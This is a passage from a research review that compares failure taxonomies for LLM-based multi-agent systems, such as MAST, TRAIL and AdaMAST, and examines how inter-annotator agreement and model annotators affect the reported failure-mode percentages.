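Cemri and colleagues argue in the April version that the lack of a dominant category shows balanced coverage rather than the biases of particular system designs. Stoica (2026), a co-author, repeats in slides that no category dominates. But the balance depends partly on how the modes are grouped. The three categories contain five, six and three modes, and moving reasoning-action mismatch into system design would raise that category's share of the October labels to 57%.

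The new name for the first category fits its contents better, because a repeated step or a lost message is not obviously a specification problem. But the name also implies a cause. A broken requirement is counted under system design even if the model failed to follow a clear instruction, so the 44% is not evidence that system design caused those failures.

Both versions are still in use. Stoica's slides have "specification issues" as the first category, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the April split. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the October shares but presents them as rates measured in its own agents' runs. Its numbers, including 15.7% for step repetition and 11.8% for disobeying the task, match MAST's so closely that they are almost certainly the original figures and should not count as a replication.

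The mode numbers can cause confusion too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches one of its failures to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target, but in MAST, mode 2.4 is information withholding. Names and definitions are therefore more reliable than numbers for comparing papers.

### Whether better models would be enough

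Cemri and colleagues conjecture that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to address all the failure modes in MAST (the base model is the language model behind the agents). They also claim that many failures come from organizational design and coordination rather than from the limitations of individual agents.

These claims need different evidence. The conjecture would be true if even one of the fourteen modes remained with better models, and loss of conversation history almost certainly would. The stronger claim is about the source of a large part of the failures, so researchers would have to show how many a change of design could prevent and how many a better model would prevent with the design unchanged.

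Part of the support comes from research on human organizations. Cemri and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Perrow for the idea that an organization of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if its structure is flawed. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in complex, tightly connected systems, such as nuclear power plants, small faults can combine into a serious accident that no single operator caused. Cemri and colleagues also cite Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin for the idea that well-defined design principles can prevent such failures. Roberts and Rochlin studied high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work, such as flying aircraft from carriers, with very few serious accidents.

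The two lines of research fit together less easily than this suggests, because Perrow doubted that better organization could prevent such accidents in the riskiest systems. The analogy also relies on the assumption that the organization's members are competent. This is fair for trained plant operators, but the competence of language-model agents is the point in dispute.

Many of the labels seem to describe a weak model. Disobeying the task and repeating steps make up 27.5% of the October labels, and an agent working alone can do either. Some of the appendix examples are simple mistakes. In one, AG2's assistant had to work out a forgotten quiz score from eight other scores and an overall average of 70. It counted ten quizzes instead of nine and answered 130, which is higher than any of the other scores. The right answer is 60. Cemri and colleagues label the run "no or incomplete verification".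 A second agent might have caught the error, but a model that counted correctly would not have needed the check.

They reply that a system may break a requirement because its roles or workflow are flawed, the user's prompt is poor, the model misunderstands the instruction, or the model understands it but doesn't comply. They hold that a well-designed system should be able to work out reasonable details from a brief request, so users should not have to write longer prompts.

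In experiments, Cemri and colleagues raised ChatDev's task success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points by changing its role instructions or its verification step, while keeping the same model and user prompts. The original failures therefore can't all have been beyond the model's abilities. Cemri and colleagues accept that better models would help, but they compare agents to people, who run into organizational problems even with human-level intelligence.

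This experiment is good evidence that design matters, but it does not test the conjecture. Testing it would require the reverse comparison, keeping a system's design fixed and replacing its model with a much stronger one. Cemri and colleagues take the failures that remained after the repairs as a sign that the systems need deeper changes to their organization, but those failures could equally reflect the limits of GPT-4o.

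*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that an engineer could predict a team's typical failures from its layout, at least at the coarse level of its own experiment. It draws on three case studies in which teams of agents estimated probabilities. In a pipeline, later agents accepted thin evidence from earlier ones and gave a confident estimate. Where agents criticized each other's views, a correct minority opinion disappeared. Where they had to reach consensus, they settled near a midpoint, a failure that did not map cleanly to any MAST mode. The cases make the idea plausible, but three are too few to establish that each layout reliably produces its own kind of failure.

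*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports the conjecture as something the study "finds", and uses it to justify a system in which redundant agents reach a consensus on each piece of a task. Such a system could well catch the miscounted quizzes, because several agents are unlikely to make the same mistake, but better models should also make fewer individual mistakes of this kind. Consensus would not have helped with the ribbon problem, where several assistants could have agreed that there was no answer and still received the message telling them to continue.

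## Other schemes and how they divide the same failures

MAST records whether each failure mode occurred anywhere in a run. Other researchers label a single step in the trace, a part of the agent, a phase of the task, a component of the software or an exchange between agents. The choice of what to label largely determines which failures a scheme can describe, and it often suggests who should fix them.

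### Errors at individual steps

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labeled each error at the step where it occurred. Its traces use a standard logging format that divides a run into spans, each recording one operation, such as a model or tool call. For each error, an annotator marked the span, chose a category, quoted the evidence and rated the impact. Four annotators found 841 errors in 148 traces, nearly six per trace.

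TRAIL has twenty categories in three areas:

- Reasoning errors include inventing facts or tool results, misreading a tool's output, misunderstanding the task, choosing the wrong tool and breaking a required format.
- System execution errors include badly described tools, missing access keys, refused requests and timeouts.
- Planning and coordination errors include losing context, repeating tool calls, drifting from the goal and organizing subtasks badly.

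MAST has no equivalent of TRAIL's second area. If a run stops because an outside service blocks further requests, an annotator using MAST could at best call it premature termination. Errors in this area are rare in TRAIL, but Deshpande and colleagues argue that they matter because agents often cannot recover from them.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with high-level reasoning and with understanding what a task requires. A broken format is weak evidence for that, and annotators rated about 44% of the errors in this group as low impact. The setup also contributed to these errors. For the traces from SWE-bench, the bug-repair benchmark, the researchers added constraints to the agent's instructions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. But SWE-bench traces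 are only about a fifth of the traces that contain errors, so the constraints probably don't explain most of the 42%.

One TRAIL example shows how a step-level scheme can hide a problem between agents. A manager agent wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. Deshpande and colleagues label this a tool selection error. In MAST it would be a reasoning-action mismatch, which falls under inter-agent misalignment. Because TRAIL's label counts the search agent as a tool, it groups a failed delegation with choosing the wrong search function.

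### Parts of an agent and phases of a task

*AgentDebug* introduces a taxonomy that groups failures by the part of the agent that failed: memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action or system-level operations. The failed runs come from ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks), WebShop (a simulated online store) and GAIA (questions that require web search and files).

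The paper's main argument is that one early error often spreads through later decisions, so a debugger should look for it first. Its debugging method was 24% more accurate than the strongest alternative when every part of the diagnosis had to be right, and 17% more accurate at finding the step where the error occurred. Feedback from the method also improved task success by a relative 26%.

These groups work for a single agent but are awkward for a team. In the AppWorld login failure, the phone agent had the username requirement in its context and left it out of a message. An annotator could call this a failure of memory or of action, but neither label would show that another agent needed the information.

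*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) sorts failures by whether they happen during task planning, task execution or response generation. The causes included poor planning, code that did not work and inadequate refinement between attempts. In the study, agents working together attempted 34 programming tasks and completed about half. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lists the study's corpus as 204 runs with 104 failures.

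The phase in which a failure occurs is easy to identify because logs are in time order, but it is less useful for finding the cause. A bad plan could come from a vague request, a weak model or a planner that never received a key fact. Inadequate refinement is also hard to assign to one phase, because an annotator has to compare several attempts to identify it.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines ten failure modes that combine parts and timing, and groups them by whether the failure appears in reasoning, control flow or action. The control-flow group contains failing to stop, stopping too early and looping. MAST has close equivalents of all three but puts two under system design and one under task verification. In MAST's October 2025 figures, the three make up 34.3% of all labels, more than the entire inter-agent misalignment category. Grouping them under control flow would therefore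 make it look like one of the main problems.

One of the reasoning modes, insufficient context, applies when essential information is missing from a model's input. It describes the same failure as information withholding, but from the receiver's side. In the login case, the supervisor's context lacked the username rule. The label would apply whether the phone agent had left the rule out or the harness had dropped the message. The mode is therefore easier to assign, but a developer still has to find out where the information was lost.

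### The component where a failure began

In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that MAST and the schemes based on modules and phases mostly describe how failures look. Their main example is step repetition. A developer who learns that an agent repeated a step still doesn't know what to change. They therefore sort failures by where each one began.

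One dataset contains 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users build agent systems by connecting nodes in a visual editor. Each node does one job, such as calling a model, looking up documents, choosing the next branch, running code or using an outside service. The workflows included travel planning, program repair and market research.

To find the origin, Ma and colleagues look for decisive actions. An action is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would turn the failed run into a success. If several actions qualify, the root is the earliest:

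$$i^{*} = \min\{\, i : \text{correcting action } i \text{ makes the run succeed} \,\}.$$

In one of their cases, a user received a travel plan that did not fit the available time. The user traced the problem through seven dependencies between nodes to a planning agent that had ignored travel time when it divided up the task. The agent's prompt did not list the constraints it had to respect, and the repair was to revise the prompt.

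More than half the failures originated in nodes that call a model or run an agent. Logic and control nodes came second and document lookup third, while code and template nodes caused very few. The models were not always at fault when a failure originated in an agent node. The travel failure, for example, is counted there, but its cause was an incomplete prompt.

In 32% of failures, the problem began at one node and became visible at another. The figure was about 40% for model and agent nodes and 45% for logic and control nodes, so the average for the remaining kinds of node must have been below a quarter. A developer who inspected only the node where the failure appeared would therefore look in the wrong place about one time in three, and more often if an agent was responsible.

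*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies a fault's type, symptom and root cause separately, instead of sorting failures by symptom or cause alone. This suits step repetition well, since it can be recorded as a symptom while its cause remains open.

Two other schemes also focus on one point in a failed run. *Aegis* (2025) covers failures between an agent and its environment. Its researchers labeled 142 failed traces at the first subtask the agent did not complete, and left out corrected mistakes that did not affect the outcome. TRAIL annotators would count many of those mistakes, so the Aegis and TRAIL percentages are not comparable.

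*AgentRx* (2026) gives annotators a checklist of questions for each category. One category covers requests that no available tool can fulfill, such as asking an agent to listen to an audio file when it has no way to process audio. MAST has no mode for this. Annotators can also name a new category when none fits, which makes gaps in the scheme easier to notice.

### Exchanges between agents

A practitioner surveyed in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* considered coordination between agents a bigger problem than individual tool failures. That is one person's experience, but most of the schemes above cannot be used to test this view because they have few labels for exchanges between agents.

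*Understanding Communication Failures* studies these exchanges. Its six categories apply to debates, and a debate can belong to more than one.

| Category | What it covers | Specific labels | Share of 3,211 failed debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group does not detect or repair an error, or loses a correction | 5 | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | The group agrees too early, drifts or chooses badly | 4 | 83.4% |
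| Coordination and orchestration | The roles, the moderator or the procedure cause or worsen the failure | 2 | 53.0% |
| Tool and evidence use | Agents do not find, understand, share or check evidence | 4 | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and task understanding | An agent misreads the task or draws an invalid conclusion | 5 | 43.3% |
| Communication and deliberation | Agents do not exchange or challenge reasoning effectively | 6 | 14.2% |

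The paper's main text gives 24 labels with 11 finer ones below them, but its appendix defines 26 labels and 11 finer ones. The test of how many traces are enough to find every label also uses 26, so 26 is probably correct.

The share for recovery is very high partly because the corpus contains only failed debates of more than one round, so every group had at least one chance to correct itself and failed to do so. The low share for communication also depends on how the categories are defined. Premature consensus, for instance, could reasonably count as a failure to challenge other agents, but it belongs to the consensus category.

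The same behavior can also fall into different categories depending on its effect. When agents switch answers, the drift counts as a consensus failure if it makes the majority unstable and as a recovery failure if it pulls agents away from a correct answer they had already found. Classifying by effect captures more of what happened, but annotators have to judge the effect of an event as well as recognize it.

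Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, study pairs of agents in a more controlled setting. They split the information for a puzzle so that neither agent can solve it from its own half. A single agent with both halves usually can, and the researchers use its score for comparison. If $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of a model with all the information and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average for two copies with half each, the collaboration tax is

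$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}.$$

They sort failures by what was missing from the conversation, using four questions:

- Grounding: did every claim come from information that one of the agents had stated?
- Querying: did at least one agent ask the other a specific factual question?
- Integration: did a message combine both halves before the decisive claim?
- Re-derivation: did the agent receiving the answer recompute it before the conversation ended?

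Each question separated failed pairs from successful ones, though most failed conversations fell short on at least two. When only one was missing, it was most often querying. A lack of querying also fits the login failure, where the supervisor never asked what the username field required.

This scheme needs two agents with different information, so it covers far fewer systems than TRAIL, but its comparison with a single agent measures how much performance a model loses by having to coordinate. Across the 11 models tested, more capable models lost less, though even the strongest lost something, and the weakest lost about half of their solo success. More capable models therefore seem to coordinate better too, which makes it harder to sharply separate failures of the model from failures of the team.

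### The place of the repair

AdaMAST's three axes (system-level, role-specific and domain-specific) sort failures by where a developer would fix them. For a set of mathematics problems, one role-specific code described a coordinator that had to combine conflicting final answers from different branches. A numerically consistent physics derivation that violates a physical law would be a domain-specific failure. MAST could record only its consequences, such as poor verification.

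AdaMAST also works for single agents, in which case its role axis names phases of the work or stays empty. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues compared AdaMAST's codes with TRAIL's categories by having the same panel of annotators apply both to TRAIL's traces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with TRAIL's human experts was 0.68 for AdaMAST's codes and 0.52 for TRAIL's own categories, even though the experts had used TRAIL's categories for their labels. The comparison concerned broad areas of failure, so it doesn't show that AdaMAST's individual codes were more accurate.

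*TRACE* instead sorts failures by the ability that an agent lacks. Its three categories are failures in matching actions to plans, in monitoring progress and in evaluating outcomes, and it links each failure to skills such as self-correction or keeping track of the current state. It recommends training with detailed feedback on each step. MAST was built to identify patterns that better system design could fix, whereas *TRACE* focuses on the model. Many failures would fit both schemes, so the fact that a taxonomy favors a remedy is weak evidence that the remedy is right.

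*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) starts from what a user expects when delegating work. An agent that applies a fix without the necessary tests and review has failed in execution, even if the fix turns out to be correct. The scheme also counts it as a failure when an agent departs from a plan that it proposed and the user tacitly accepted. One of its categories is resource inefficiency, which MAST's developers deliberately removed from their own taxonomy. The AppWorld run in which two agents took ten rounds to retrieve ten songs would fit this category.

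### Single agents and teams

Most of these schemes can describe at least some failures of an agent working alone. The exceptions matter because if a label applies equally to one agent and to several, we can't conclude from the label alone that teamwork caused a failure.

| Scheme | What receives the label | Material studied | Use with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | A whole run | 1,642 traces | Most modes; two need a second agent |
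| Deshpande and colleagues | A step | 148 traces | Yes, and part of the material comes from one |
| *AgentDebug* | A part of an agent | Failed runs from three benchmarks | Yes |
| *Exploring Autonomous Agents* | A phase of the task | 204 runs on 34 tasks | Possible, though the study concerned teams |
| Ma and colleagues | A node in a workflow | 307 failures | Yes, if the agent is part of a workflow |
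| *Understanding Communication Failures* | A debate | 3,211 failed debates | Only some labels, mainly for reasoning and evidence |
| Sun and colleagues | A stage of a conversation | Two-agent runs on 32 tasks | No |
| AdaMAST | The place of a repair | Traces from each target system | Yes |

The corpora also differ in how informative they are about teams. TRAIL's GAIA traces come from a manager with search agents, but its SWE-bench traces come from one agent with a code interpreter. The debate corpus consists entirely of teams but leaves out software development, shared files and long tasks that depend on memory. A developer of a system like ChatDev might therefore find more relevant examples in a smaller collection.

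### The failed login under four schemes

The table below classifies the login failure under several of these schemes. Only the MAST label comes from that scheme's creators. The other labels illustrate how the published definitions could apply, and another annotator might choose differently.

| Scheme | Likely label | Event behind it |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Information withholding | The phone agent does not report that the username must be a phone number |
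| TRAIL | Authentication error, then resource abuse | The application refuses the login, and the agents keep trying |
| Ma and colleagues | A root at the supervisor's node | The supervisor's first instruction gives an email address as the username |
| *Understanding Communication Failures* | Poor information sharing, or tool result not shared | The phone agent keeps the application's requirement to itself |

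A developer using TRAIL's labels would find the refused request and the repeated attempts. These are the easiest events to see in the log, but the application was working correctly, and a limit on retries would only end the run sooner. TRAIL has no label for a fact missing from a message. The nearest is probably a task orchestration error, and the developer could not tell from that label what was missing.

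The rule used by Ma and colleagues selects the earliest action whose correction would have rescued the run. Here that is the supervisor's instruction, because the first login would probably have succeeded if the supervisor had supplied the phone number. The result leaves out the phone agent's omission, which came later. This may be unfair to the supervisor, which might not have seen the application's documentation when it gave the instruction, but the rule applies even if the agent had no way of knowing that a change was necessary.

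The debate taxonomy has two labels, in different categories, for almost the same omission. It classes poor information sharing as a communication failure, which occurs in 29 debates, and a tool result that agents ignored or did not share as an evidence failure, which occurs in 300. The second label also includes results that an agent saw and disregarded, so not all 300 are cases of withholding. Even so, counting only the first label could miss a large share of the cases where agents withhold information.

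MAST can also classify some failures better than the other schemes. It labels the failure in MetaGPT's chess program "incorrect verification" because the tests checked only that legal moves worked. TRAIL has no category for inadequate tests, so an annotator would have to label the missing rules as a failure to follow instructions and might never record the weak testing. *TRACE* has no obvious category for the ribbon problem, because the assistant had the ability it needed and the conversation gave it no way to finish. MAST covers that problem as a failure to recognize when to stop.

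## How far human annotators agree

The failed AppWorld login gets a different label from each scheme because the schemes divide failures differently. Two people using the same scheme can also disagree. If they often do, the percentages in a table of failure modes depend on who labeled the traces. Researchers therefore have several people label the same traces independently and measure inter-annotator agreement.

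### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of decisions on which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading for failure modes, because most modes are absent from most traces. If two annotators each find information withholding in 2 of 100 traces, with no trace in common, they agree on 96 of the 100 traces even though they never agree that withholding occurred.

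The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. In the withholding example, $p_e = 0.02^2 + 0.98^2 \approx 0.961$, so kappa is about −0.02 despite the 96% agreement.

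An annotator who checks five traces for MAST's fourteen modes makes 70 yes-or-no decisions. Suppose two annotators each answer yes 11 times, or a little over twice per trace. Chance agreement is then

$$p_e = \left(\tfrac{11}{70}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{59}{70}\right)^2 \approx 0.735.$$

If 10 of the yeses coincide, each annotator has one yes that the other lacks. They agree on 68 of the 70 decisions, and kappa is $(0.971 - 0.735)/(1 - 0.735) \approx 0.89$.

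Some researchers use Jaccard overlap instead. For the sets of labels $A$ and $B$ that two annotators assign, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of labels they share divided by the number that either one used. It ignores the decisions on which both said no, so a large number of absent modes can't inflate it, but it has no correction for chance. The table gives all three measures for the same pair of annotators.

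| Shared yeses, out of 11 each | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.1% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 91.4% | 0.68 | 0.57 |

With so few yeses, a single judgment can noticeably change a kappa from five traces. Losing one shared label lowers kappa by 0.11 but raw agreement by less than three points.

In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud software, two reviewers accepted or rejected diagrams of how each fault had spread, which one annotator had prepared with the help of software. They agreed on 97.4% of the decisions, but each accepted nearly 97% of the diagrams, so chance agreement was already about 94% and kappa was only 0.59. They also agreed on 97.2% of a sample of 180 failure-mode labels, disagreeing on about five, with a kappa of 0.53. They rejected so few labels that kappa is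 a poor guide to how well they could tell good ones from bad ones.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. With three or more, researchers can average it over the pairs or use a version by the statistician Joseph Fleiss:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}, \qquad \bar{P}_e = \sum_j p_j^2.$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, and $p_j$ is the share of all labels that belong to category $j$. Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from the annotators' pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator assigns each label.

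### MAST's agreement study

Cemri and colleagues tested their draft taxonomy in three rounds. In each round, three annotators independently labeled five traces, and the group then discussed the results. The discussions took about ten hours in total, not counting labeling.

In the first round, three annotators labeled five traces, with an average kappa of 0.24. The annotators had experience with agentic systems, and the draft taxonomy came from a reading of more than 150 traces, so the first definitions clearly left a great deal to personal judgment. The annotators rewrote, split, merged, added and removed failure modes until all three agreed on which ones occurred in the five traces. They then labeled five new traces, each from a different system, and reached 0.92 before any discussion. They reached 0.84 on a third set of five, using the same definitions.

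Using fresh traces was sensible, because agreement on the original five would only have shown that the discussion had succeeded. The published 0.88 is exactly the average of 0.92 and 0.84. It almost certainly covers ten traces, not the 15 given in the paper's introduction, because the average over all three rounds would be 0.67.

Ten traces provide 140 decisions for each pair of annotators. If yeses were about as common as in the example above, the margin of error on one pair's kappa would be roughly ±0.11. It could be larger because decisions about the same trace are not independent. An annotator who misunderstands a run early may get several modes wrong. If the group pooled all fourteen modes, as the example does, part of the score also comes from knowing which modes are common. Using the April 2025 shares and about three labels per trace, two people who guessed each mode at its usual rate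 without reading any traces would reach a kappa of about 0.13.

The 0.88 agreement score is still good evidence that these three annotators could apply the finished definitions consistently to common failures, but it is very weak evidence that they could do so for rare ones. The April figures imply one label for ignored input and about ten for information withholding in a little over 200 traces. A random sample of ten traces would contain no ignored input about 95% of the time and no information withholding about 60% of the time. When a failure mode is missing from the sample, the annotators agree that it is absent, but that agreement doesn't show whether they would have recognized it.

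It is also unclear whether new annotators would agree as closely using only MAST's written definitions and examples. The original annotators had shaped the definitions together, and after hours of discussion they probably shared conventions they hadn't written down, such as how many repeated searches count as step repetition.

Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.79 on OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems they did not use to build the taxonomy. The paper is inconsistent about whose agreement this was. The introduction gives the figure after describing the application of the model annotator to the two systems. The methods section describes an inter-annotator study on the new traces in the same terms as the earlier human rounds, with no further changes to the taxonomy. A third passage mentions agreement "with human annotators", which fits either account.

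The methods section is more specific, so it is somewhat more likely that the 0.79 measures agreement between people. If so, it is more useful than the 0.88 to anyone applying MAST to another system, because the definitions stayed fixed while the systems changed. In the 70-decision example, the drop from 0.88 to 0.79 corresponds to about one fewer shared label across five traces. If the 0.79 instead measures agreement between a model and people, MAST has no published figure for human agreement on systems outside the original five.

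Researchers do not agree on how high kappa should be. Cemri and colleagues cite a 2012 article by Mary McHugh for the view that values above 0.8 are strong. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) cites the same article for a minimum of 0.60 and adds that many texts argue for 0.80.

### New annotators and new traces

In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues provide the best indication of how well MAST's ideas work when other people use them. They ran AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on 200 web tasks and kept 536 failed runs. They derived four broader categories from MAST and extended one to cover execution failures. Three annotators practiced on examples, then independently marked every category that applied to each run and chose one as primary.

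| Category | MAST modes behind it | Agreement between pairs | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | Disobey task specification | 93.9% | 0.70 |
| Repeated or stalled progress | Step repetition; unaware of termination conditions | 79.2% | 0.37 |
| Unresolved runtime condition | Fail to ask for clarification; task derailment | 86.2% | 0.72 |
| Plan-action-outcome inconsistency | Reasoning-action mismatch | 88.4% | 0.69 |

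Raw agreement is a poor basis for ranking categories, as the first and third rows show. Annotators agreed more often about broken constraints than about unresolved conditions, but kappa is slightly lower for broken constraints because annotators marked them in most runs and would often have agreed by chance.

The low kappa for repetition matters most for MAST, because the two modes behind that category make up 28% of MAST's October 2025 labels. Repetition is harder to label than it looks, since an annotator has to decide whether a second attempt was reasonable. Luan and colleagues added a rule that repetition counted only if the agent repeated itself after it was clear from the trace that its plan could not work. One justified retry, or a retry with new information, did not count. Even with a rule of this kind, all three annotators agreed in only 69% of the runs on whether the category applied.

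For the primary category, Fleiss's kappa was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.69). This figure needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the raw agreement and the final labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 89.9% of their choices, so a kappa of 0.62 implies chance agreement of about 73%, which is possible only if one category received at least 84% of the choices. But no category has more than 38% of the final primary labels, even though the fourth annotator who decided them kept at least one of the three original answers in full for 81% of the runs. If the original choices had followed the final distribution, chance agreement would be about 28%, and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.86.

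The four yes-or-no decisions in the table are closer to what MAST's annotators did, and their kappas also average 0.62. That is well below MAST's 0.88, although four broad categories ought to be easier to apply than fourteen narrow ones. The changes to the categories may explain part of the gap, as may the web tasks, which differ from most of MAST's material. Still, 536 runs are much stronger evidence than ten, and these annotators learned the categories from written guidance and practice cases. A developer who hands MAST to colleagues should probably expect agreement closer to 0.62 than to 0.88.

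*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports Jaccard overlap for its debate taxonomy. Three annotators labeled each of 200 failed debates, and their labels overlapped by 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the specific ones. The 0.82 looks about equal to MAST's 0.88, which is a kappa and so on a different scale. In the 70-decision example, the pair with a kappa of 0.89 had a Jaccard overlap of 0.83.

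The comparison overstates agreement in the debate study, however, because its broad categories are so common. Failures of recovery, for example, appear in nearly all the failed debates. Two people who guessed each category at its usual rate, without reading the debates, would have an overlap of about 0.52. Rescaling 0.82 so that this chance overlap counts as zero, as kappa does, gives roughly 0.62. The adjustment is rough, since the rates come from a model's labels and the rescaled figure is not a true kappa, but it suggests that agreement on broad categories of debate failure is good but not exceptional.

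### Which failures people agree on

An average can hide large differences between failure modes. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports a separate kappa for each failure mode in teams of agents that discuss medical cases. Two experts labeled 330 cases, and their average kappa was 0.76. Their kappa was 0.88 for whether an incorrect consensus had suppressed a correct minority view, but only 0.65 for whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning. An annotator who knows the correct answer can identify a suppressed minority view mostly by tracking which agents held it. Identifying deference requires judging why an agent changed its mind, which may not be clear from its messages.

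*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found a similar difference for agents that carry out research projects. Three experts each labeled the same 50 runs. They found it easier to label failures that left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the written report, than to judge the quality of the agent's thinking. The study therefore treats its results on the depth and adaptability of the agents' reasoning as less certain. Information withholding is probably among the harder failure modes to label because it leaves no line in the trace.

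Annotators often agree more on where a run went wrong than on how to categorize the error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error in each run and assigned it a category. Fleiss's kappa for the step where the error occurred was 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 0.67 on longer runs with more code. Agreement on the category was "fair" in both sets, which on the usual scale means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators also looked for the critical step and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the 15% of runs that two people labeled. They had the reference solution and could run the program, so they could work backward from the failed test.

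Luan and colleagues found a similar gap. All three of their annotators chose the same point of failure in 74% of the runs, but the same complete set of categories in only 52%. They agreed on the whole answer, which also included the primary category and the type of step, in 39%. A developer who wants to know both where and why a run failed therefore gets a less reproducible answer than either of the first two figures suggests.

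The differences in what annotators label also make it hard to compare studies. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note that each study builds its own throwaway labeling tool, and that it is unclear what the smallest unit of a run should be. Kappa measures different things when annotators choose one step out of hundreds, decide whether to accept somebody else's label, or make fourteen yes-or-no decisions, even if the values match. The *Annotrace* tool accepts several trace formats and measures agreement between any two annotators, which could remove some of the accidental differences between studies.

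### Agreement and correctness

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Two people who read the login trace might both mark "fail to ask for clarification" because the supervisor never asked about the username format. Their kappa for that trace would be 1 even if both overlooked that the phone agent had seen the requirement and left it out.

In the study by Luan and colleagues, a fourth annotator reviewed each trace together with the three earlier answers and could overrule a unanimous vote. The first three had agreed on everything in 210 runs, and the fourth changed the answer in 23 of them. Across the whole dataset, the fourth annotator removed 16 labels for broken constraints that all three had assigned, and added 123 category labels that none of them had. Of the additions, 86 were for repeated or stalled progress. The study had no outside test of who was right, so the fourth annotator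 may have been mistaken in some cases.

Some datasets report unanimous labels that annotators reached through discussion rather than independently. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), whose labels identify the agent and step responsible for each failure, three annotators divided the failed traces among themselves. They then jointly reviewed the uncertain cases, checked samples of each other's work, and discussed inconsistencies until they had a common standard. The final labels reflect unanimous agreement. Such discussion probably removes many careless mistakes, but the resulting consensus does not show how often a new annotator would choose the same agent.

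The labels in TRAIL, the dataset of errors at individual steps, show a different weakness. Deshpande and colleagues report that annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found that the annotators sometimes placed an error in a tool's output and sometimes in the model's response, even for related problems. In some cases, the written justification contradicted the passage that the annotator had marked. Inconsistent placement would lower agreement if two people annotated the same traces. A reader can detect a contradictory justification from one annotator's work, provided that the annotator had to write down a reason.

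Agreement studies are weakest at revealing failures that the scheme does not cover. If none of MAST's fourteen modes fits a failure, careful annotators will mark every mode absent and agree perfectly. It can also be hard to tell whether a mode fits. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) tested whether MAST could express failures that developers had described on GitHub. Matching the categories of the two schemes left 33 of 50 sampled failures without a MAST label, while inspecting the same failures individually left 39. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, which gives a kappa of about 0.32.

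*MASIF* (2026) is the closest thing to an independent re-annotation of MAST's own traces. It relabeled 1,048 of them under a different scheme and added 780 traces from two other systems. A language model did the labeling, so this does not test whether other people would choose the same MAST modes. However, two people audited 45 of the combined traces and together found 21 failures that the model had missed. Five of the 21 were found by both people, an overlap of 0.24.

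Overlap that low suggests there were more failures to find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by counting how many animals appear in both of two separate catches. If the two auditors worked independently and each found about the same number of failures, this method gives an estimate of about 34 missed failures, including 13 that neither auditor noticed. The true number could be higher, because both people tend to find the failures that are easy to see.

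## Language models as annotators

People would need about 1,300 hours to label the 1,642 traces in MAST-Data at the original MAST study's pace of about 48 minutes a trace. Cemri, Pan and colleagues instead labeled almost all of them with a model annotator, a language model that reads a trace and assigns failure modes (researchers often call this LLM-as-a-judge). MAST's percentages therefore depend mostly on how well one model recognizes each mode.

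### From a trace to fourteen answers

The annotator is OpenAI's o1. Its prompt contains the trace, definitions of the fourteen modes and some human-labeled examples. For each mode, o1 answers yes or no and gives a reason. The prompt omits whether the run succeeded, which should make o1 less likely to report a fault just because the task failed. The average cost was $1.80 per trace, ranging from $0.37 to $4.14 across frameworks, so labeling the whole collection would cost just under $3,000.

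In the failed AppWorld login, o1 would have to notice the phone agent's omission while also checking the trace for thirteen other modes.

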